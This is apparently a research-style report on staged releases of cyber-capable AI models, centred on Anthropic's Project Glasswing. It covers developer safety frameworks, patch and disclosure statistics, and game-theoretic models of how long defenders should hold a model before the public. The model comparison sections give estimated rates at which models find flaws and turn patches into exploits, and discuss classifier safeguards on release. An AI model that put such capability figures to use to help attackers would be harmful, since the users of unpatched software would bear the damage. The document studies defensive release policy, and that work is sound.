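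The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. According to the footnotes in Mythos Preview's system card, the policy didn't require Anthropic to withhold the model. Glasswing, the most elaborate staged release so far, was therefore voluntary, and Anthropic could end it at any time.

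Anthropic's policy promises to delay development and deployment if the company has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Both promises cover only models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic judged that neither Mythos Preview nor Mythos 5 could do either, so the promises didn't apply to them. The company says it remains free to pause in other cases.

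When Anthropic determines that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It has no such deadline for adding protections. The determination may also come well after staff begin using the model. The LessWrong post raises a similar problem with partner access. It argues that Anthropic's duty to publish its risk analysis of Mythos Preview should have started when the first partners got access, and that the company seems to have counted from 7 April instead.

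OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter about order. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards must already work during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. But OpenAI hadn't specified the safeguards for Critical when it rewrote the framework in April 2025, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time. In August 2026, with Astra already in training, the company was still building and extending its protections, and it promised to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, groups its safeguards into those for research, internal use and outside use.

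The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses early-warning tests to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level of capability in areas that include cyberattacks. Once a model reaches such a level, the company reviews the case for its safety before general release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires this review before large-scale internal use.

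None of the three frameworks specifies how many days defenders should have a model before the public does, or when to add more defenders. They also base readiness on the model's safeguards, so a developer can meet every condition on the day its classifier passes the tests, even if nobody has installed fixes for the flaws that early users found. Anthropic's promise to give the US government access to models before a broad release also doesn't specify how long before.

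## Did early access for defenders help in Project Glasswing?

Project Glasswing protects people only if maintainers fix the flaws it uncovers, and users install the fixes, before attackers find the same flaws. Anthropic publishes counts for the open-source code it scans itself, and public CVE records list the flaws that the partner companies disclosed in their own products.

### From 6,202 findings to 75 patches

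By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| The model rates a finding high or critical | 6,202 |
| People check it | 1,752 |
| They confirm that it is a real flaw | 1,587 |
| They confirm that it is high or critical | 1,094 |
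| Maintainers receive a report | 530 |
| Maintainers patch it | 75 |

People had checked only 28% of the findings because the work is slow. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's staff, reproduced each flaw and reassessed its severity. If reviewers confirmed the other 4,450 findings at the same rate, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws, though that estimate is too high if they started with the most convincing findings.

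The checks removed 165 findings that weren't real flaws and another 493 that were real but less serious than the model had rated them.

The 530 reported flaws appear to include 175 that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked, with the model's own severity rating, and about 355 that had been checked, so they are not simply a subset of the 1,094. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting to be reported. Before sending a report, someone has to find out whether a fix already exists and write up the details, and some overloaded maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

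Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530. Anthropic says the number is low because the 90-day deadline was still some way off, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were short of time. It also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average is not very reassuring, because it presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. A public ledger that Anthropic opened the same month partly addresses the second objection. For each finding, it lists a code computed from the text of the report, and any change to the text would change the code. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can use the code to check that the text hasn't changed since the code was listed, but not to judge whether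 the flaw was serious.

### Six months of reports

Later counts cover flaws of every severity. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) give the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
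| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The confirmed total is also an overcount because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

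Checking possible flaws remained slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000, so it began offering projects unreviewed reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends this service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed.

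By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check. Glasswing's fix rate of 12% is in the range that Lbath and colleagues found for flaws reported in bulk. The rate will probably rise, because at least half of the live entries in Anthropic's ledger appeared after early September, so many maintainers had had less than two months to respond.

Unchecked reports can take up maintainers' time with little benefit, as happened to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he received 45 of them. Of the 34 he had looked at by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low-severity. The other nine still awaited a decision, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's reviewers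 confirmed a much higher share, 94%, but cURL is one project, and researchers have already searched its code heavily.

VulnCheck judged the programme harshly. It counted only 217 fixed flaws in the public ledger, 15 more than in September, while Anthropic had listed 1,668 new duplicates. The dashboard shows 629 fixed flaws, and the two counts probably differ because the ledger omits most details of a flaw until its disclosure deadline has passed. Even by the dashboard's count, seven out of eight reported flaws had no known patch.

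Companies repair their own code much faster. Anthropic says that business customers using its scanning product with the public model Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, since they didn't have to go through volunteers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a larger number for the company's own systems, though a "security issue" may be minor.

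Under the disclosure rules Anthropic announced in November, maintainers have only 30 more days to fix serious flaws already past the old 90-day limit (IT之家, *AI找漏洞太快*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will start publishing those still unfixed. Attackers could then learn of some flaws through a programme meant to get flaws fixed before attackers knew about them.

### Mozilla's 271 fixes

Firefox is the best case for early access. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as more than ten times the number found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier two-week search, in February, found 112 issues, of which 22 received CVE numbers and 14 were high severity, according to Intel 471. Anthropic's comparison evidently uses the 22 issues with CVE numbers. Some of the increase may also have come from a longer search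 or better tools rather than the newer model.

The programme worked well at Mozilla because one organisation could do every step from finding a flaw to releasing the fix. Mozilla employs people who know the code and can ship a fix to users within days. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

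That was too optimistic, at least for 2026. GLM-5.3's successful attacks on Firefox came months after the 271 fixes, and some of the attacks relied on a flaw that nobody had published. Fixing that many flaws must make an attacker's search harder, but one remaining flaw in the right place can still be enough for an attack to succeed.

### Thirteen companies with the model and 267 without

Anthropic's open-source counts leave out what its partners found in their own products. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records to compare 13 companies and organisations with early access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese companies. None of the Chinese companies could join because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025.

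The main comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. Mosk measured how much disclosures grew for the partners and for the Chinese companies, and attributed the difference to access. For example, if the partners' disclosures had tripled while the Chinese companies' rose by half, the estimated effect would be a doubling. The estimate is valid only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without the programme.

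Disclosures by the companies with access rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese companies, or roughly 36 extra flaws per company per month. Disclosures of flaws capable of above-average damage rose even more, by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a crash reveals.

The companies also don't seem to have been working through a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. A company that reserves the number only when a fix is ready would show a short delay anyway, but a backlog would have raised the median.

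The partners' own security teams found about 4 of the published flaws per company per month before access and 32 afterwards. These teams had the model, so this is the most direct evidence that it helped. However, a few large companies raise the average considerably. When Mosk gave proportional growth at each company equal weight, the increase was about 78%. Some companies may also have started crediting their own staff more often, but counting flaws that appear in the company's own advisories without any credit still gives a rise from 8 to 43.

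More discoveries could have left vendors with too many flaws to fix. To test this, Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it told a vendor about a flaw and when the fix came out. Relative to other vendors, the partners fixed these reported flaws no more slowly than before, and the data make a slowdown of more than about 13% unlikely. Linux distributors still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users. Both measures cover only flaws that were fixed and disclosed, so they would miss a backlog of unfixed ones.

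Many flaws may still be waiting to be disclosed. The partners told Anthropic that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month for the whole group. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious, but Mosk's data include no disclosures by the company in April or May. A company that runs software on its own servers can often fix a bug without telling anyone, so some of the undisclosed flaws may already be fixed.

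### How much of the rise came from early access?

With only thirteen companies in the group, one or two unusual ones could distort the result. Microsoft and Google published about two thirds of the group's flaws between June and September. The increase is still between 100% and 139% when any one company is left out, and a test that treats each company as a single observation also finds a clear effect.

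Selection is a bigger problem, because Anthropic chose the partners for their importance. They are larger than the Chinese companies and might have found more flaws in 2026 even without Mythos. Mosk found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before the partners got early access in March, and a test with the launch date set a year earlier showed no effect. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days. If the authorities had begun suppressing disclosures after the launch, the partners would have looked better by comparison, but Chinese companies published more of their own flaws than before.

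The Chinese companies lacked every leading American model, not just Mythos, which weakens the comparison in a way these checks can't fix. Mosk's adjustment for Opus 4.6, which came out in February, reduces the estimated effect of Mythos from 120% to about 63%. That may be a little too low, since the adjustment attributes March's effect to Opus 4.6, although partners were already using Mythos that month. The adjustment doesn't cover GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, about two weeks after Glasswing began. Epoch AI reports that some people consider GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, although it was well behind on the exploit-writing tests described earlier.

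Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large companies outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, which could use the public American models. The increase was about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have joined the programme in June. Much of the gap between this 40% and the 120% in the Chinese comparison comes from the shorter period, since the Chinese comparison showed increases of about 27% and 68% over February in the first two months of access.

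The comparison group includes Cloudflare, which Anthropic named as a partner in May, so the group wasn't entirely without access either. Cloudflare alone published too few CVEs to affect the result much, but Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations at launch. If more of the 26 were among them, the true effect is larger than 40%.

However, the number of flaws that outside researchers found in the partners' products tripled, from about 18 to 54 per company per month, even though those researchers had no access to Mythos. The partners' own teams account for only about a third of the total increase. Public AI models, and excitement about what they could find, probably explain much of the rest.

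Epoch AI (2026) confirms that the surge was real and wide. It counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 large organisations and found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Mythos was about 490. The 21 include Oracle, Adobe, SAP and Samsung, which were not launch partners. In Mosk's data, Oracle's disclosures rose from 28 a month before the launch to 719 between June and September, though Oracle may have had access by then. Epoch AI also suggests that more people were looking for flaws and that they had better tools.

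Early access therefore probably increased disclosures, but by less than 120%. An increase of around 50%, in the range of the 40% and 63% estimates, seems a more reasonable guess for what Mythos added beyond the AI tools that large Western companies could already buy.

### A smaller share exploited, but the same number

Attackers can read disclosures too, so Mosk checked the CISA and VulnCheck catalogs for signs that attackers had exploited the extra flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese companies. The share exploited within three months fell by a similar proportion relative to the 26 large companies outside China.

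But the number of exploited flaws showed no clear change relative to those 26 companies. The exploited share therefore fell mostly because the partners published more flaws. Before the launch, they published about 343 a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those within three months, or 1.9%. In April and May, they published about 675 a month, and attackers still exploited about 6.5, or 1.0%. Mosk estimates a somewhat larger fall, of two thirds, but the margin of error easily includes a halving.

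This kind of dilution is almost inevitable because of how companies find flaws. They often learn of zero-days because somebody caught an attacker using one, but they can also find flaws by scanning their code, without an attack to alert them. Adding hundreds of flaws found by scanning lowers the share that were exploited, even if no attacker would ever have found them.

If early access had prevented attacks, the number of zero-days in the partners' products should have fallen. Mosk found no clear fall, but this is a weak test. The partners had only about four zero-days a month, and before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already developed most of the ones they used in the summer. For all flaws exploited within three months, the standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%, which is consistent with Glasswing having prevented many attacks or none.

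The one-month comparison with Chinese companies is particularly fragile. The first evidence of an attack typically appears 175 days after publication for Chinese products and on the same day for the partners' products, so a one-month window misses most attacks on Chinese products. Over three months, the fall relative to Chinese companies was no longer statistically significant. Mosk considers the decline suggestive but not established.

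The catalogs also record whether anyone has exploited a flaw, but not how many victims there were, so the count of exploited flaws would be the same even if quick patching had halved the number of victims of each one. Mosk has no data on whether users installed the fixes, and so can't measure the protection they received.

The results are more useful for judging whether the extra disclosures helped attackers. Public exploit code for the partners' flaws increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, and a widely used scoring system rated the new flaws just as likely to be attacked as the old ones. Attackers had many new flaws to exploit but apparently didn't exploit more of them. This would be expected if attackers are limited by time, so it is less reassuring about attackers with cheap AI agents.

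VulnCheck found something similar for the flaws credited to Anthropic itself. Attackers had used only 2 of 442 by November. One would expect a low rate if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers found them, so it doesn't establish VulnCheck's conclusion that Anthropic overstated the danger.

### Who was left out

The launch partners had some of the best security teams in the world. Giving them the strongest tool could leave everyone else further behind, including small software companies that might need it more. Palo Alto Networks, a partner, said at the launch that such models should reach open-source owners and "defenders everywhere" before attackers get them, according to SecurityBrief US. Mosk raises the same problem internationally. Companies in China and Russia couldn't join, so a private company's access rules had much the same effect as an export control.

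Anthropic replies that fixing the partners' software protects many more people than just the partners. A hospital that runs Windows benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw, if the hospital installs the update. Releasing the model to everyone would also have given it to attackers, since Anthropic didn't yet have safeguards it trusted. Meanwhile, the company pointed other defenders to its public models, which could already find many flaws, and offered security teams the tools its partners had used. When it expanded the programme in June, Anthropic said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. The $35 million in credits it announced in August are partly for patching flaws in widely used open-source projects.

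This is a good argument for starting with the makers of operating systems and browsers, but it is much weaker for software that none of the partners maintains. The same hospital may keep its patient records in a program from a small vendor that never got the model, and Microsoft's fixes don't protect that program. They also don't help the owner of a Chinese-made router, a kind of device that attackers often take over in large numbers.

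Outside researchers may have made up for a little of this. Mosk followed 7,237 of them, many of whom earn bounties for reporting flaws. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected, judging by researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many as expected in other companies' products outside China. They were just as likely to stay active. They probably shifted because the partners' teams were now finding the easy flaws first, so searching elsewhere paid better. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch, since these researchers' share of finds was already drifting down in 2025.

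The 57% fall is also a relative figure, and newcomers more than filled the gap, so outside reports to the partners still tripled overall. The shift didn't help everyone else much either. Of the researchers Mosk followed, 981 had worked mostly on the partners' code, and they had each found only about one flaw in other companies' code every four years. Multiplying that rate by two and a half adds roughly 30 flaws a month across the group, compared with the more than 3,000 a month that companies outside both China and the programme were already publishing before the launch.

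## How long should defenders have a model before everyone else?

A developer that gives defenders a model first has to decide when their head start should end. Economists have studied the similar question of how long someone who privately reports a software flaw should wait before telling the public. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public body that sets the waiting period and a vendor that then decides when to release a patch. The best period in their model gives the vendor enough time to write the patch but is short enough to make the vendor hurry.

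### Why a deadline beats both instant publication and secrecy

An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. A vendor can finish a patch sooner by putting more people on it, so a patch that takes x days costs $3.6 million divided by x, or $60,000 for 60 days and $120,000 for 30. Attackers who find the flaw on their own cause losses of $1,000 a day while it is secret, and losses are $20,000 a day if it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a tenth of these losses and its customers bear the rest. For simplicity, all customers install the patch the day it comes out.

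| Details become public | Patch arrives | Losses from attacks | Cost of the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at once | day 42 | $850,000 | $85,000 | $935,000 |
| after 30 days | day 42 | $280,000 | $85,000 | $365,000 |
| after 60 days | day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| after 90 days | day 90 | $90,000 | $40,000 | $130,000 |
| never | day 190 | $190,000 | $20,000 | $210,000 |

With no deadline, the vendor takes 190 days, because working slowly saves it money and other people suffer most of the losses. Publishing the flaw immediately makes the vendor work faster, but leaves its customers exposed to everyone for 42 days. A 60-day deadline works best. Missing it would cost the vendor $2,000 a day and save only $1,000 a day, so the vendor finishes on day 60. Real vendors seem to behave much like this. In the Zero Day Initiative's reports, the median fix arrives just inside the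 120-day limit.

The 30-day deadline is too short. The vendor won't pay to patch the flaw in less than 42 days, so the deadline doesn't bring the patch forward any further and leaves the flaw public for 12 days without one. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) found signs of the same problem when it examined deadlines of 45 to 182 days that three research organisations had recently adopted. It found strong evidence that the 182-day deadline sped up patching, but indirect evidence that 45 and 60 days might be impractical. The 30-day deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic have now announced will work only if AI has made quick patches much cheaper than they were in 2011.

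The best deadline also depends on how easily attackers can find the flaw on their own. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a hacker, several vendors and users who must decide whether an update is worth installing. Releasing an update reveals the flaw, and Canann concludes that this can be the best policy only if searching for zero-days takes the hacker little effort. A hacker who would find the flaw anyway learns little from the update. In the invented example, if AI raises the losses during secrecy from $1,000 to $10,000 a day, the best deadline falls from 60 days to 42. It falls no lower because the vendor still won't finish any sooner.

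### The Oracle's Gambit

Landolt and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to the developer of a model that helps both attackers and defenders. They treat the release as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond. The developer moves first by choosing a window, W, measured in one-week rounds. (This W is a length of time, unlike the earlier W, which was the date on which a system gets protection.) During the window, defenders have the new model and attackers have the previous one. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The developer can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the old model for all 48 rounds of the game.

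One defender and one attacker then race over one, two or three flaws. In each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then strike in every remaining round. Once the patch ships, the attacker can also work out an exploit from it without having found the flaw.

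Each attempt succeeds with probability κ (kappa), which depends on the step and on the model that side is using. After a failure, the side can try the same step again in the next round. Shipping always succeeds, but a shipped patch protects nobody until users install it. If the patch ships in round r, the share of systems that have it by a later round t is

coverage(t) = min(1, ρ × (t − r)),

where ρ (rho) is the share of all systems that get the patch each round. With the paper's value of 0.11, every system has it about nine rounds after it ships. An attack in round t does damage of

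d × (1 − coverage(t)),

where d is the damage from one round of attacks when no system has the patch. Landolt and colleagues set d to 1, so they measure everything else in units of that damage.

They solve the race backwards from the last round, working out what each side should do given what would follow. This gives the defender's welfare, u(W), which is a negative number: the expected damage over the whole game plus a cost of 0.05 for each action the defender takes, with a minus sign in front. The developer then chooses the window that maximises

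U(W) = u(W) − c × W,

where c is the cost of keeping the new model from the public for one more round, also set at 0.05. The developer should therefore extend the window until another week would improve the defender's welfare by less than 0.05.

In the disclosure example, the wait has a deadline to put pressure on a slow vendor. The defender in this game needs no such pressure because it already does whatever keeps the expected damage lowest, so the only reason to limit the window is the losses from delay.

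### A race between two pipelines

If an attempt succeeds with probability κ in each round, success takes 1/κ rounds on average. Adding the average waits for all the steps gives the average time to a finished exploit or a shipped patch. The success rates below are from Landolt and colleagues. The last two columns assume both sides have the same model.

| Model | Find the flaw | Write an exploit | Write a patch | Test the patch | Exploit ready (rounds) | Patch ships (rounds) |
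|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 3.2 rounds (1/0.31) to find the flaw and 3.8 (1/0.26) to write the exploit, or about 7.1 in all. The defender needs 3.2 rounds to find the flaw, another 3.2 to write the patch, 2.7 to test it and 1 to ship it, or about 10.2 in all. The exploit is ready about three rounds, or three weeks, before the patch. If the developer gives Mythos Preview only to the defender, the attacker has to use Opus 4.6 and needs about 11.7 rounds, so the patch ships about a week and a half before the exploit is ready.

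This reversal is less decisive than the averages suggest. At the same rates, the chance that the patch ships before the exploit is ready is about 25% when both sides have Mythos Preview and about 49% when the attacker has only Opus 4.6. The head start roughly doubles the defender's chance of patching first, but the exploit is still ready first about half the time.

The attacker's lead comes from models improving more at writing exploits than at writing and testing patches, as well as from the attacker having fewer steps. Landolt and colleagues attribute the lead to the number of steps, which means that the attacker finishes first when both sides share a better model. But the table shows that with GPT-4o and o4-mini the patch ships first on average, even though the attacker had fewer steps then too. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the success rate for writing exploits rose by a factor of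 6.5, while the rates for writing and testing patches rose by factors of 3.4 and 3.1.

A shared model could therefore help defenders if it were better at writing and testing patches. Doubling Mythos Preview's success rates for those two tasks would bring the average shipping date down to 7.2 rounds, almost level with the attacker, without any head start. This agrees with the paper's sensitivity analysis, in which those two rates most affected attack success and the defender's welfare. Training a model to test patches better might help defenders as much as delaying its release.

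### Twelve weeks or twenty-four

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window is 168 days (24 rounds) if there are two flaws and 84 days (12 rounds) if there is one. With two flaws, the 168-day window lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under a public release to 0.27, the same as when both sides have GPT-4o. The actual gap between Glasswing's launch and the public release of Fable 5 was 63 days (nine rounds).

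The 12-round window is consistent with the waiting times. After 12 rounds, the patch for a single flaw has shipped in about 75% of races, and an attacker with the old model has finished the exploit in about 64%, so withholding the new model for longer would change the outcome of few races. The window is longer with a second flaw, probably because each side can work on only one flaw per round, which makes the race last longer.

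Even the best window prevents only part of the damage. Under a public release, the defender's welfare is −13.22. The 24-round window improves it by 3.48, or about a quarter, at a delay cost of 1.2. If both sides get the same model at once, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview barely changes the defender's welfare (from −13.79 to −13.22), although attacks become more frequent. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

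They also tested whether uncertainty about the success rates changes the answer. For each pair of successive models, they drew 150 sets of rates from the range of estimates and solved the game for one flaw each time.

| New model (previous model) | Draws in which a head start was best | Median best window | Reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 rounds | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 rounds | 32% |
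| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 rounds | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 rounds | 23% |

A head start is the best choice in most draws for every pair, but the longest window is, strangely, for o4-mini, which is much weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. This happens because the best window depends mainly on how many weeks the race takes, and the race takes longer with slow models. A successful attack also does the same damage whichever model helped with it. The length of the window is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and a developer that took these numbers literally would have held back o4-mini for nearly six months.

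### How much depends on the assumptions

Landolt and colleagues estimated the success rates with a version of the Delphi method, which pools the estimates of several experts. GPT-5.1 played all five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each saw the same evidence, which was mostly benchmark results but also included the Zero Day Clock, whose recent figures exaggerate how fast attackers have become. Because one model played all five, they probably share most of their mistakes, so the spread between their estimates understates the real uncertainty, and the 80% to 95% in the table is probably too confident.

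The length of a round is a bigger problem. According to the panel, Mythos Preview has a 29% chance per week of turning a patch into an exploit. In Anthropic's Windows test, it succeeded at a similar rate, on 8 of 21 patches (38%), but within 18 hours rather than a week. AI might speed up the defender's early steps as much, since models can also find flaws and draft patches quickly, but it can't make a hospital restart its servers sooner.

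The game also assumes that patches are installed faster than they are. The value of ρ comes from an average repair time of 63 days, but Landolt and colleagues treat day 63 as the day every system has the patch. If coverage grows steadily and reaches 100% on day 63, the average system gets the patch after about 32 days. For the average to be 63 days, steady growth would have to take 126 days. Neither schedule has a long tail like the one in Qualys's data, where a fifth of the machines were still vulnerable after 91 days.

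A rough calculation shows how much these choices matter. It replaces every random wait with its average and adds up the exposure after the exploit is ready. Each day is weighted by the share of systems still unpatched, so a day on which half of them have the patch counts as half a day.

| Length of a round | All systems patched after | Exposure, both sides have Mythos Preview | Exposure, attacker has Opus 4.6 | Reduction |
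|---|---|---|---|---|
| one week | 63 days | 53 days | 22 days | 59% |
| one week | 126 days | 85 days | 53 days | 38% |
| one day | 63 days | 35 days | 30 days | 13% |

In the last row, the head start gets the patch out a day and a half before the exploit is ready, but only about 2% of systems have installed it by then. Being one model ahead helps much less when both sides work in days and users still take months to install patches. Faster installation would fix this, and so would a larger difference between the two sides' models. A longer window wouldn't, because the attacker finishes on day 12 with the old model.

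The cost of delay is another assumption. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and picked 0.05 from the part of the range where the best window is neither zero nor the whole game. Their finding that some head start is worthwhile holds across the costs they examined, but the best length depends on the cost. In the earlier example, each week of delay costs users $10 million. For 0.05 to be right, a week of attacks on a single fully exposed flaw would have to cost $200 million, or 4,000 break-ins at $50,000 each. That is about nine times the number of systems compromised in the PaperCut campaign, so it would be far too high for an ordinary flaw. But the game has at most three flaws, while a real head start covers thousands, and their combined damage might justify the figure.

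Landolt and colleagues note that a developer weighing its own costs may choose too short a window. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds that a developer might instead keep a model restricted after the security reason has gone, because restricted access can bring in subscription revenue and make customers dependent on the developer.

The two players are also simpler than real ones. The attacker loses nothing by attacking and wants only to cause damage, whereas real attackers exploit only about 2 in every 100 disclosed flaws. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. There is also only one defender, so everyone who protects systems gets the model on the first day. In reality, the owners of most software aren't partners. During the partners' head start, these owners and their attackers both still have the old model, as they would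 under an embargo. At the paper's rates, this is a little better for them than a public release, because the attacker's average lead is 1.5 rounds instead of 3.1. But when the head start ends, their software may still contain the flaws that the new model can find.

### When attackers don't wait for the release

The attacker in the Oracle's Gambit gets the new model only when the developer releases it, though leaks and rival models can end a head start earlier. Commey includes this possibility. A head start succeeds in Commey's model if defenders have their protection in place before attackers get an adequate substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

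P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ (mu) is the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, λ (lambda) is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ (tau) is the length of the window. The average time to deploy is 1/μ, and the average time to a substitute is 1/λ. The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The second is the chance that one side or the other has finished before it does close.

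In one of Commey's examples, deployment takes two years on average, attackers need three months to get a substitute, and the window lasts a year. The head start then succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would barely raise that, to about 11.1%.

The formula also lets us compare a longer window with faster work. Suppose attackers need 120 days on average to get a substitute.

| Average time to deploy protection | 63-day window | 168-day window | One-year window |
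|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 53% | 66% | 67% |
| 30 days | 74% | 80% | 80% |

Halving the deployment time helps more than almost tripling the window, and it doesn't keep the model from anyone. After 168 days, extra time adds almost nothing in either row because one side has almost certainly finished. The formula treats deployment as a single event, so its result is best read as the chance for one typical organisation, and the slowest organisations would do much worse.

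Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, argue on practical grounds for faster deployment. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people more time but doesn't cure anyone. Before a hospital or water utility can use a powerful model, they say, it needs tools that fit its equipment, staff who can supervise them, and often outside engineers to install them. One example they give of such help is a US government programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals. Without this kind of work, they expect a head start to hide the problem until the restrictions end.

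### The missing option of a release with safeguards

The Oracle's Gambit has no option for a public release with classifiers, like Fable 5's, and Landolt and colleagues list safeguards among the things to add. Adding them could make the best window much shorter. If a classifier has a 90% chance of keeping attackers from using the new abilities until defenders have finished, another week of delay prevents only a tenth as much expected damage as it would without the classifier, while ordinary users lose just as much by waiting. A developer with a good classifier should therefore open general access much earlier than the 24-round result suggests, but a developer with a weak one can't rely on this argument.

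Commey compares four policies for releasing open-weight models: controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards that skilled users can remove, and immediate release with few restrictions. With Commey's starting values, the head start ranks first, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, immediate release with safeguards is best in 44% and the head start in 31%. Controlled access is best in 18%, mostly when many unskilled people would misuse the model.

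These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend strongly on the ranges of values Commey chose. Widening the ranges raises the share for controlled access to 32%. At the starting values, the best head start is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year limit. The comparison still shows that removable safeguards can be worth having. They may deter someone who wants to cause trouble but can't modify a model, though they won't deter a government agency.

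### A date or a condition

Both models measure a head start in time, but a developer could instead end it when a condition is met. Anthropic did this in May 2026, when it promised a general release of Mythos-class models once it had developed much stronger safeguards. OpenAI also tied Astra's release to safeguards. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber risk, and delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening and testing the protections.

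These conditions, like the developers' safety frameworks, concern the model's safeguards, not the software that attackers would target. Fable 5 came out 18 days after an update in which Anthropic reported patches for only 75 of 530 serious flaws. Commey proposes conditions that measure protection directly, such as tested patches, protected systems, coverage of important open-source components and support for organisations that couldn't otherwise ship a fix.

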